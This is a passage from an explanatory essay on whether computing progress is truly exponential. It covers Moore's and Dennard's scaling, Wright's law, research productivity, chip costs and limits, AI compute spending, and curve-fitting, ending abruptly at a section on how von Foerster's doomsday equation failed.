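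Moore wrote that the industry "changed the slope" of density growth when companies adopted the same faster schedule. For years, a new manufacturing process had arrived about every three years, and each one doubled the density of components. When companies recognised the pattern, they began aiming for two years to get ahead of their competitors. Because they all did this, industry-wide density growth rose from about 26 to 41 percent a year.

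Mollick's history suggests that competition set the pace before the road map did. Moore told him that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the forecast. Only a few American companies could then make the most advanced memory chips, and any trouble they had delayed the whole generation. This changed with the 64K chip, which stored about 64,000 bits. Most American manufacturers tried techniques meant for the following generation and fell behind schedule. Japanese companies, which had just completed a research programme with $250 million of government money, improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world sales of this kind of memory.

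Mollick argues that from then on, a company that fell behind the curve lost customers to faster rivals, and one that tried to get ahead of it risked delays that were just as damaging. He measured the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months.

Mollick also found that some of the trend's regularity came from the way people presented it. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because no product of those years came close to the greatest complexity that manufacturers could have achieved. Omitting them was reasonable, since Moore wanted to show what manufacturing made possible. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Intel's other co-founder, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles without explaining the gap, and Mollick thinks readers therefore saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth.

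A plan works only if its targets are physically possible, however strong the belief and competition behind it. Mead told Courtland that he and his student Bruce Hoeneisen had worked out how far transistors could shrink before electrons leaked through their insulating layers, in research first presented in 1968. They concluded that engineers could get down to 150 nanometres with the materials they already used, about a hundred times smaller than anyone had expected. The physical limits therefore left the industry room for decades of shrinking, which planning could not have created.

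### What happens when a transistor shrinks

Physics also explains why shrinking transistors was worthwhile. A transistor in a modern chip is a switch. A voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel underneath, which is separated from the gate by a thin insulating layer. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how to make this switch smaller while keeping it working properly. Their method, known as Dennard scaling, uses a single number, κ (kappa), the factor by which the transistor shrinks.

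1. Divide every dimension by κ, including the thickness of the insulator. The transistor's area falls by κ², so κ² times as many fit on the same chip.
2. Divide the voltages by κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurity atoms that make silicon conduct. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the small transistor behaves like the large one.
3. The current then also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses κ² times less.
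4. The chip has κ² times as many transistors, each using κ² times less power, so it gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before.
5. The gate's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by κ. The time to switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it falls by κ as well.

If κ = 1.4, lengths shrink by about 30 percent, the chip holds twice as many transistors, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the chip runs no hotter. The energy per switching operation is power multiplied by time, so it falls by a factor of κ³, to a little over a third of its previous value. BGU VLSI Systems Center's *Lecture 4*, a set of university slides, lists these gains together. Engineers gained density, speed and efficiency at the same time, whereas they usually have to give up one quality to improve another. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition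 for Moore's law* (2026) points out that without constant heat per unit of area, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. It calls Dennard scaling necessary but not sufficient for Moore's Law.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors with κ = 5, which shortened the channel from five micrometres to one. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the measurements from the small devices closely matched those from the large ones. They also found an exception, because a switched-off transistor still leaks a little current and the voltage needed to suppress the leak doesn't shrink with the transistor. That limited how far engineers could lower the voltage, and this kind of scaling ended in the mid-2000s.

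Unlike Moore's Law, Dennard's rules hold for untried conditions, as long as their assumptions are met. In 1974 an engineer could use them to calculate how a transistor that nobody had built would behave. But the rules don't include time, so they would be just as true if the industry had shrunk its transistors every twenty years instead of every two or three. The physics explains why engineers could repeat the same step for the same proportional gain, as exponential growth requires, but not how quickly they took each step.

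### Learning by producing

Wright's law offers one answer to the question of speed. Under this law, a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number built, and economists have since found similar patterns in many products.

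If *C* is the cost of one unit, *Q* the number ever made and *a* a constant, then

*C* = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). For a fall of 20 percent, 2^(−*b*) must equal 0.8, so *b* is 0.32. Now suppose that yearly production grows exponentially at rate *g*. Cumulative production soon grows at the same rate, so *Q* = *Q*₀*e*^(*gt*), where *Q*₀ is its starting value. Putting this into the formula and taking logarithms gives

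ln *C* = constant − *bgt*

The logarithm of cost falls in a straight line over time, so cost falls exponentially at rate *b* × *g*. The growth rate *g* and the rate of cost decline are both continuous rates. For example, growth of 50 percent a year is a continuous rate of 40.5 percent. Multiplying that by *b* = 0.32 gives 13 percent, or a fall of 12 percent over a full year. The table shows the result for several rates of growth.

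| Growth of production per year | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 3 years |
| 50% | 12% | 5 years |
| 10% | 3% | 23 years |
| 0% | Smaller every year | Longer for each halving |

When production grows steadily, a chart of cost against time looks just like Kurzweil's charts, even though the passage of time does not itself lower costs. (The section "How accurate trend forecasts have been" covers statistical tests that try to separate the effect of time from that of production.) If production levels off, each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as long as the one before, and cost stops falling exponentially.

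Chips fit this account in part. Moore wrote that for a period in the 1970s, the total number of transistors ever made more than doubled every year. Production later grew more slowly. Moore compared yearly output with the number of ants in the world, and by his estimates it rose from one transistor per ant in the early 1990s to a hundred by 2005, or roughly 40 percent a year. During this later period, companies went from introducing a new manufacturing process every three years to one every two. Progress should have slowed if it depended on production alone, so production was probably one cause among several.

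Mollick agrees that the cost of a memory chip fell quickly as output rose, but he doubts that this was learning and attributes it to economies of scale, the savings that come from producing in large volumes. Manufacturers lose those savings if output falls, but they keep most of what they have learned. The difference has limited importance for forecasting, because under either explanation costs keep falling exponentially only if production keeps growing.

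### The research behind each doubling

Chip makers also had to keep expanding their research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could produce exponential growth forever. But in a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in the chip industry fell by 6.8 percent a year on average, halving about every ten years. Doubling the density of chips came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The line on the logarithmic chart stayed straight because companies hired enough researchers to make up for the decline.

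The evidence is against Kelly's guess that if communism had won the Cold War, even Soviet scientists would have seen chips improve exponentially with constant effort. By the formula above, an industry with the research staff of the early 1970s and today's research productivity would need about 36 years to double chip density, instead of two. This figure overstates the slowdown, because a smaller industry would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so fast.

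Kurzweil could reply that research on any one technology gets harder, but a new technology then takes over. Bloom and colleagues looked for this effect in the US economy as a whole, where new products should make up for the exhaustion of old ones. They found that since the 1930s, research effort had grown 23-fold while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns economic productivity rather than computing power, but it shows no sign of the offsetting effect Kurzweil expects.

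He has a better reply in his own model, where computers help produce the knowledge that improves computers. The research needed for each doubling grew 18-fold over roughly four decades, while the density of chips grew about a millionfold. If computers could replace researchers, the supply of research would grow far faster than the need for it, and progress would speed up. The arithmetic is correct, but how much of the work computers can take over depends on their software, so the hardware trend can't show whether this will happen.

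### Solar panels since 2009

Kelly used solar panels to argue that belief was not enough to make a technology improve exponentially. Solar panels, like chips, are made of silicon, and investors would have liked the cost of panels to halve every two years. He wrote that prices had been falling for two decades, "but not exponentially".

Kelly was wrong about the past, and later price declines make the mistake clearer. According to Our World in Data, the price of solar modules fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after inflation, which is about 12 percent a year, or a halving roughly every five years. Prices stalled for part of the 2000s because purified silicon was scarce, and this may have misled him. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90 percent between 2010 and 2023. Kelly was right that solar power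 did not keep up with chips, but its cost did fall exponentially.

The result mainly supports the explanation that rising production lowers prices. Solar module prices fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity, and capacity grew by about 40 percent a year. Under Wright's law, these figures imply that prices would fall by about 10 percent a year, close to the actual 12. Some of the growth in production was surely caused by falling prices, since cheaper panels sell better. But governments, notably those of Germany and China, paid for much of the growth before solar power could compete on price.

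Solar panels got cheaper without having to shrink, which also counts against Kelly's suggestion that exponential progress happens in things that get smaller. Their efficiency didn't keep doubling either, since an ordinary silicon cell can't turn more than about 30 percent of sunlight into electricity. Belief that prices would fall did play a part, because governments would not have paid for panels they expected to stay expensive, but it lowered prices through the factories that their money helped keep busy.

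### How far each explanation supports a forecast

If exponential progress is built into technology, a forecaster can expect it to continue but can't say how fast it will be. The forecast also can't be proved wrong if forecasters may change what they measure whenever the curve flattens. Kelly expects every particular trend to flatten, after which people start to care about a different quantity and plot that instead. In this way, he writes, Moore's Law "redefined" will never end.

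A plan supports a forecast for as long as the companies behind it know what to do next and expect to profit from it. In 2005, Moore said he could see how to make the next four generations of chips, further ahead than ever before, but that he could see only a decade or so. That is a good basis for a ten-year forecast, but Kurzweil forecast forty years ahead in his book of the same year.

The physics of shrinking transistors can be used to forecast what smaller ones can do, down to the size at which its assumptions fail. Engineers may be able to go below that size by changing the materials, which Mead and Hoeneisen's limit of 150 nanometres assumed would stay the same. By 2005 the insulating layer in Intel's transistors was only a couple of molecules thick and leaked current, and Moore reported that an experimental material had cut the leak more than a hundredfold. Engineers can therefore use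 a physical limit to predict at what size they will need a new idea, but not whether they will find one.

Wright's law is the best basis for a long forecast because it depends on the growth of production, which forecasters can check. It also shows how much a forecast for 2045 depends on assumptions. If cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and production grows by 50 percent a year from 2026, then by 2045 cumulative production will have risen about 2,200-fold and cost will have fallen to a twelfth of its 2026 level. If production grows by 10 percent a year instead, cost in 2045 will still be more than half its 2026 level.

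## Physical and economic limits on computing growth

The twenty years since Kurzweil's 2005 book are a good test of his claim that computing keeps its pace when a particular method reaches its limits. Several of the trends behind his curve slowed in that time. Growth in clock speed slowed first, followed by the decline in cost per transistor and then growth in transistor density.

### Clock speed and heat

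Dennard scaling required a lower voltage with each generation, which engineers could manage only while leakage stayed small. At room temperature, the current through a switched-off transistor falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold at which it turns on, so lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts can increase leakage tenfold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates that leakage power rose from 0.01 percent of switching power at the one-micrometre generation of chips to roughly 10 percent at 100 nanometres. Engineers therefore had to slow the voltage reductions. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts around 1990 to about 1.2 volts in the mid-2000s, but have since fallen only to about 0.7 volts.

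If engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of 1.4 without lowering the voltage, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4, because it is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared and only the capacitance falls. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre at the same clock speed, and twice as much if the clock also runs 1.4 times faster.

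Manufacturers responded by holding clock speeds down. Intel's Pentium 4 went from 1.5 gigahertz at its launch in 2000 to 3.8 in 2004, a rate of doubling every three years. At that pace, processors would have reached nearly 400 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz. Designers now use extra transistors mainly to do more operations at once, which helps only with work that programmers can split into parallel parts.

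In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry's road map projected that current leaking through transistors would soon use more power than switching them. The projection was wrong because manufacturers adopted a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of the channel, which cut leakage by orders of magnitude.

### Density at the newest nodes

The road map, an international project since 1998, ended in 2016. By then few companies still made the most advanced chips, and their customers had different needs. The engineering society IEEE publishes a successor. According to Ho and colleagues, its 2022 edition forecast that the distance between neighbouring gates would fall from 48 nanometres to only 38 by 2037. If spacing in the other direction shrank by the same proportion, transistor density would rise by 60 percent in fifteen years.

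The 48-nanometre spacing is from a manufacturing process, or "node", called 3 nm. Node names no longer describe any dimension of the transistor, so the density gains that manufacturers claim are a better guide. The table shows the gains claimed by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The N3E logic figure comes from TSMC's page on mobile chips, and the whole-chip figure of 1.3 comes from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node*.

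| New process | Compared with | Logic density | Whole-chip density |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (2018) | N16 (2015) | 3× | – |
| N3E (2023) | N5 (2020) | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| N2P (2026) | N3E (2023) | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| A16 (2026) | N2P (2026) | – | up to 1.10× |
| A14 (planned for 2028) | N2 (2025) | over 1.2× | – |

Between TSMC's N16 and N7 processes, logic density doubled about every 1.9 years, in line with Moore's 1975 forecast. From N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028, it grows by a factor of about 2.3, which is a doubling every six or seven years. Doubling every two years would give a factor of sixteen. The density of whole chips grows even less than that of their logic because memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* put the gain in memory density at 3 nm below a factor of 1.3.

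A defender of Moore's Law can point out that it counts components per chip, not per square millimetre. On Nvidia's processors, that count doubled every 2.9 years between 2016 and 2024, from 15 billion transistors on the P100 to 104 billion on each of the two large chips joined in the Blackwell package. Counting Blackwell as a single chip with 208 billion transistors shortens the doubling time to 2.1 years.

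### The cost of a transistor and of a factory

Moore originally asked in 1965 how to make each component as cheap as possible, and by that measure the slowdown came earlier. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, describes a 2023 conference talk by Google's Milind Shah. Shah said the cost of a transistor used to fall by about 30 percent with each generation but had stayed flat since the 28 nm node of the early 2010s.

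Estimates differ on whether transistors are still getting cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the 3 nm process could make them about 15 percent cheaper in the best case, the weakest improvement in more than fifty years. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* models a rise in the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip, from about $5.40 on the N5 process to around $11 on A16. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it.

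The dispute over the cost of a 2 nm transistor comes largely from uncertainty about what TSMC charges for a wafer. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports two sets of estimates. Both put a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, but one puts a 3 nm wafer at $20,000 and the other at $25,000 to $27,000. If 15 percent more transistors fit on the new wafer and the share of defective chips stays the same, each transistor costs 30 percent more under the first set of estimates. Under the second, the change in cost is between −3 and +4 percent. On either estimate, the steep fall in transistor cost that Moore described has stopped.

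Customers still pay for new nodes because their transistors use less energy. TSMC claims that its N2P node uses 36 percent less power than N3E at the same speed.

Chip factories have become more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a factory doubles about every four years. The consultancy Simon-Kucher says a single machine for printing the finest patterns could cost more than $700 million in the early 2030s. It counts a dozen companies making leading-edge chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. With only three companies left, there is less of the competition that helped set the pace of the old trend.

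Wong, Koch and Chiang write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026) that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" although demand for chips has never been higher. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern earlier, with each gain requiring more research.

### How far away the physical limits are

Kurzweil accepts that physics limits computing, but argues that the limits are too distant to affect his forecast. They are indeed distant. On an H100, each transistor takes up a patch of silicon about 100 nanometres across, while the crystal's structure repeats every half nanometre. Ho and colleagues infer from existing estimates that the narrowest workable transistor would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. If engineers could pack such transistors edge to edge, density would rise 44-fold to 1,600-fold.

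Energy sets another limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. A bit can be 0 or 1 before the erasure and has one fixed value afterwards, so the number of possible states halves. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Because total entropy can't fall, the surroundings must take up at least that much, as heat:

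*E* = *kT* ln 2

At room temperature (300 kelvin), *kT* is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and Landauer's minimum, *kT* ln 2, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give the minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which leaves out the ln 2. They estimate that switching a present-day logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is about 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum.

Computers might get around even this limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer could avoid erasing bits by using only reversible steps, meaning steps whose inputs can be reconstructed from their outputs. Nothing known in classical physics sets a minimum energy for such a computer, but it would need circuits very different from today's.

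Conventional chips would stop becoming more efficient long before they reached Landauer's limit. A gate that works reliably needs perhaps ten to a hundred times the minimum energy, and a chip also uses energy to charge its wires. Ho and colleagues combined ranges for these energy requirements in a simulation and estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

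*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, gives a rate for estimating when chips would reach that ceiling. At 40 percent a year from 2022, conventional chips would become 200 times more efficient and reach it by about 2038. If the ceiling is five times higher, they would reach it in about 2043. Both dates fall before 2045, so the limit matters for a forecast about that year unless engineers move to reversible circuits or something equally new.

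The calculation also assumes that efficiency keeps growing at 40 percent until it reaches the limit, but a distant limit does not guarantee continued growth. Airliners have not become faster since 1958, although they fly at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Growth in the energy efficiency of computers has also slowed, far below any limit. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards. Over a decade, the first rate gives a hundredfold gain and the second a thirteenfold one. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* predicted that the trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, based on a doubling time of 1.57 years. With a doubling time of 2.7 years, it would take about 26 to 103 years.

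### Whether a new technology took over

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat ones once Moore's Law ended. The four candidates to succeed Moore's Law are graphics processors, chips designed for AI, chip stacking, and low-precision arithmetic.

Graphics processors and AI chips are silicon integrated circuits with a different layout, not a new method of computing as transistors were after vacuum tubes. A general-purpose processor uses many transistors to control which operation runs next, whereas an AI chip shares that control circuitry among thousands of multipliers. The gain is large, but designers can't remove the same overhead twice. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the H100 still uses about ten times as many transistors per multiplication as a bare multiplier would need. Removing all of that excess would give a little over three doublings in multiplications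 per transistor.

Low-precision arithmetic has even less room for further gains. AI models can work with less precise numbers, so designers have gone from 32 bits per number to 16, 8 and 4. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so each halving can save about three-quarters of that energy. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1.

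Stacking comes closest to what Kurzweil predicted. Flash memory now has hundreds of layers of cells, and AI chips sit beside stacks of memory chips. But processors still have essentially one layer of transistors, partly because heat can't easily escape from the middle of a stack. Manufacturers mostly place chips side by side instead. A chip-printing machine can expose only a limited area at once, and TSMC already joins chips into packages 5.5 times that area. It plans packages 14 times that area for 2028, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026), an article in a Taiwanese investment magazine. Bigger packages hold more computing power, but customers pay for the extra silicon.

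Kurzweil's defenders can fairly argue that the overall curve matters, not which technology produces it. The curve has kept rising. Epoch AI found that the computing performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips grew by 49 percent a year after inflation from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't raise a chip's score.

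Performance per dollar has also doubled about every 1.7 years over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. Epoch AI's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* attributes the gains to both manufacturing improvements and specialised design. Peak arithmetic performance may understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

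These results count against the expectation that computing would stop getting cheaper once transistors did. They also count against Kurzweil's 2001 formula, in which growth speeds up. For 2024 the formula implies a doubling every 11 months, about half the measured doubling time. His prediction for the level of performance per dollar was much further off. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. An H100 then cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³, or about 600 times less. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two, and gaming cards offered several times more performance per dollar, but a large gap remains after accounting for both.

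The successor claim is therefore partly right. New designs kept computing per dollar growing exponentially when transistors stopped getting cheaper. But they still used the same silicon, they work best for the arithmetic AI needs, and they did not produce the acceleration that his early dates depend on.

### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

The computing power used to train leading AI models has grown far faster than chips have improved. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the product of the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI estimated the growth of each factor since 2018. The last column shows each factor's share of the total growth, calculated using logarithms because the factors multiply.

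| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on one or more factors. Even so, only about a quarter of the growth came from the kind of progress that Moore's Law describes.

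Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to growth in training compute. A developer whose run lasts too long finishes with outdated chips and methods, and would have done better to start later with newer ones. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

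Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in AI training compute. According to the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year, while the cost of training grows 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar therefore grows only about 1.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78 percent of the growth in training compute.

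In 2025 dollars, companies bought AI chips worth about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, according to the sums of Epoch AI's quarterly figures, which exclude buildings and power plants. Manufacturers are investing to keep up. TSMC has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for factories and equipment in 2026 and expects to spend more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). 周 reports nearly twenty TSMC factories under construction.

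Spending on AI chips can grow faster than the economy only while it is a small share of economic output. In 2025 it was less than 0.2 percent of world output, which was roughly $117 trillion. If spending kept growing at its 2025 rate of 63 percent a year and the world economy grew at 3 percent, spending on AI chips would exceed world output by about 2039. Spending growth must therefore slow well before then. If it slowed to 3 percent a year and computing kept getting cheaper at the present rate, training compute would take a little under two years to double, instead of five months.

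This is a problem for Kurzweil's model too, because his "double" exponential growth depends on spending that rises exponentially. Someone who expects a singularity could answer that AI will make the economy grow much faster, so that it can afford more chips. AI might do that, but a hardware trend isn't evidence that it will.

Investors could also lose patience sooner. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) warned that chipmakers would quickly be affected if the biggest buyers slowed their spending, whether because of funding costs or slower development of new models by AI companies.

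### Memory, power and prices in 2026

Shortages were already a constraint by 2026. Wong and colleagues wrote in January that customers couldn't get enough memory chips or advanced processors, and that a lack of manufacturing equipment might soon limit production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so switching factory lines to it reduces the supply for phones and personal computers. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said more expensive components were straining consumer markets, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). Samsung, a leading memory maker, forecast that month that its quarterly operating profit would be more than 780 percent higher than a year earlier.

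Electricity is another constraint, though people disagree about how serious it is. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. New computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40 percent, so the power needed for each year's new chips grows by nearly 80 percent a year. Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI nevertheless argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years and can afford expensive electricity. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a $30,000 H100 chip used only about $3,000 of electricity over five years.

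It is less clear whether the shortages have raised the price of computing. They had not done so for AI chips by the end of 2025. Buyers in 2025 got 91 percent more performance per dollar than buyers in 2024, almost entirely because they switched to newer models. The price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 to $26,000 between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before the shortages of 2026 had their full effect. TrendForce reported that TSMC was raising its prices for several older advanced nodes by less than 10 percent in 2026, which is small compared with a yearly improvement of 49 percent. Higher memory prices may matter more, since memory is one of the most expensive parts of an AI chip. Buyers of phones and personal computers, who don't benefit from the new AI chips, are the most likely to be paying more for the same computing power.

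## Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves

Since 2016, computing power per dollar has doubled about every 1.7 years, even though progress in transistors has slowed. Extending this trend to 2045 requires an assumption about whether the percentage growth rate will change. A constant rate gives an exponential curve. A rate that falls as the quantity grows gives an S-curve, and one that rises can give a hyperbolic curve. These curves can look alike for decades before they diverge.

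### Three formulas

Suppose a few bacteria are growing in a dish. If each one divides at the same rate regardless of how many there are, the population grows exponentially. If food runs short as numbers rise, growth slows as the population approaches a ceiling, following a logistic curve. If the bacteria helped one another, so that each divided faster in a larger population, growth would be hyperbolic. In the table, *N* is the size of the population at time *t*, *N*₀ its starting size, *r* the early growth rate, *K* the ceiling, *C* a constant and *D* a date.

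| Curve | Growth rate per member | Formula | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *r*, always the same | *N* = *N*₀ × *e*^(*rt*) | Grows forever, finite at every date |
| Logistic | *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*), falling | *N* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × *e*^(−*rt*)) | Levels off at *K* |
| Hyperbolic | *N*/*C*, rising | *N* = *C* / (*D* − *t*) | Reaches infinity at date *D* |

Of the three curves, only the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. Its doubling time is always half the time left before that date. With 40 years to go, the population doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 40 years. Plotting 1/*N* instead of *N* is a simple test for this kind of growth, because for a hyperbola 1/*N* equals (*D* − *t*)/*C*, a straight line that falls to zero at *D*.

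An exponential has no such point, and its "knee" is only an effect of the chart's scale. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent bend moved from time 70 to time 7.

An exponential curve therefore can't give a date for the singularity by itself. The forecaster has to choose a level and date the singularity to the year the curve reaches it. Kurzweil's 2045 is such a date, since even his "double" exponential stays finite in every year. He has named both a millionfold and a billionfold increase in intelligence for 2045, but if intelligence doubled every year, it would reach those two levels ten years apart.

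### Why early data hide a ceiling

The next table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every two years. One grows exponentially, and the other two grow logistically with different ceilings.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
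| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After ten years and nearly five doublings, the exponential is only 3 percent above the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000. After twenty years it is twice as high as the logistic curve. Under the two formulas, the percentage gap between the curves is roughly equal to the exponential's value as a percentage of the ceiling, so an exponential that has reached 3 percent of the ceiling is about 3 percent above the logistic.

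Measurement errors easily hide a gap of that size. Suppose the true curve is the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000, and a forecaster knows the starting value and the early growth rate exactly. She measures the quantity in year 10 and calculates the ceiling from how far the measurement falls short of the exponential's 32. A perfect measurement gives her 1,000. If the measurement is 3 percent too low, she gets a ceiling of about 490, and if it is 3 percent too high, about 32,000. If it is 4 percent too high, it lies above the exponential and she finds no ceiling.

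In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the growth rate either, which makes it even harder to tell which curve the data follow. An exponential that doubles every two years and one week also starts at 1 and reaches 31 in year 10.

Larger errors hide the bend for longer. Performance per dollar can easily differ by a factor of two between computers sold in the same year. In the example, the curves don't differ by that much until around year 20, when the logistic has reached half its ceiling and has less than one doubling left. Averaging many measurements helps only if their errors are independent and the early growth was steady.

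### The doomsday equation

The American historian Henry Adams tried to date the end of acceleration long before electronic computers existed. He proposed a "law of acceleration" in 1904, after noticing how regularly coal output doubled. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he extended the law to human thought in 1909 and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Regular doubling never reaches infinity, so Adams needed another rule to get a date. He assumed that the length of each phase of history is the square root of the length of the previous one. On this rule, 300 years of mechanical thought would be followed by 17 years of electrical thought and then about four years of a last phase. But the result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is 17 years, while the same period measured in months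 is 3,600, whose square root is 60 months, or five years.

Half a century later, *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science* by the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, made a much better argument for a date. It began with the logistic curve, which fits the growth of populations of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes. These organisms mostly compete, so crowding slows their growth. Humans can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole species resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then have better technology and grow faster per person.

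To test the idea, the three collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to copy one another. They fitted a general formula to these data by least squares, which means choosing the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. The result was

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is practically a pure hyperbola. The formula typically differed from the data by about 7 percent. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, with a stated uncertainty of 5.5 years either way. The paper's full title included the date Friday, 13 November, von Foerster's birthday.

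In 1960, 66.87 years were left. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by that gives a population of 2.79 billion. In 2020, 6.87 years were left, and the same calculation gives 26.6 billion. The table compares the formula's results with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Formula ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 0.9 |
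| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.4 |

Von Foerster and his students also argued that the date was robust. They calculated that, given the equation and the evidence available at the time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This is good evidence that one curve had described population growth for a long time, but it doesn't show that the causes of that growth would persist. They also ran the formula backwards, for fun, and found that the first human lived 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began.

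### How the curve failed

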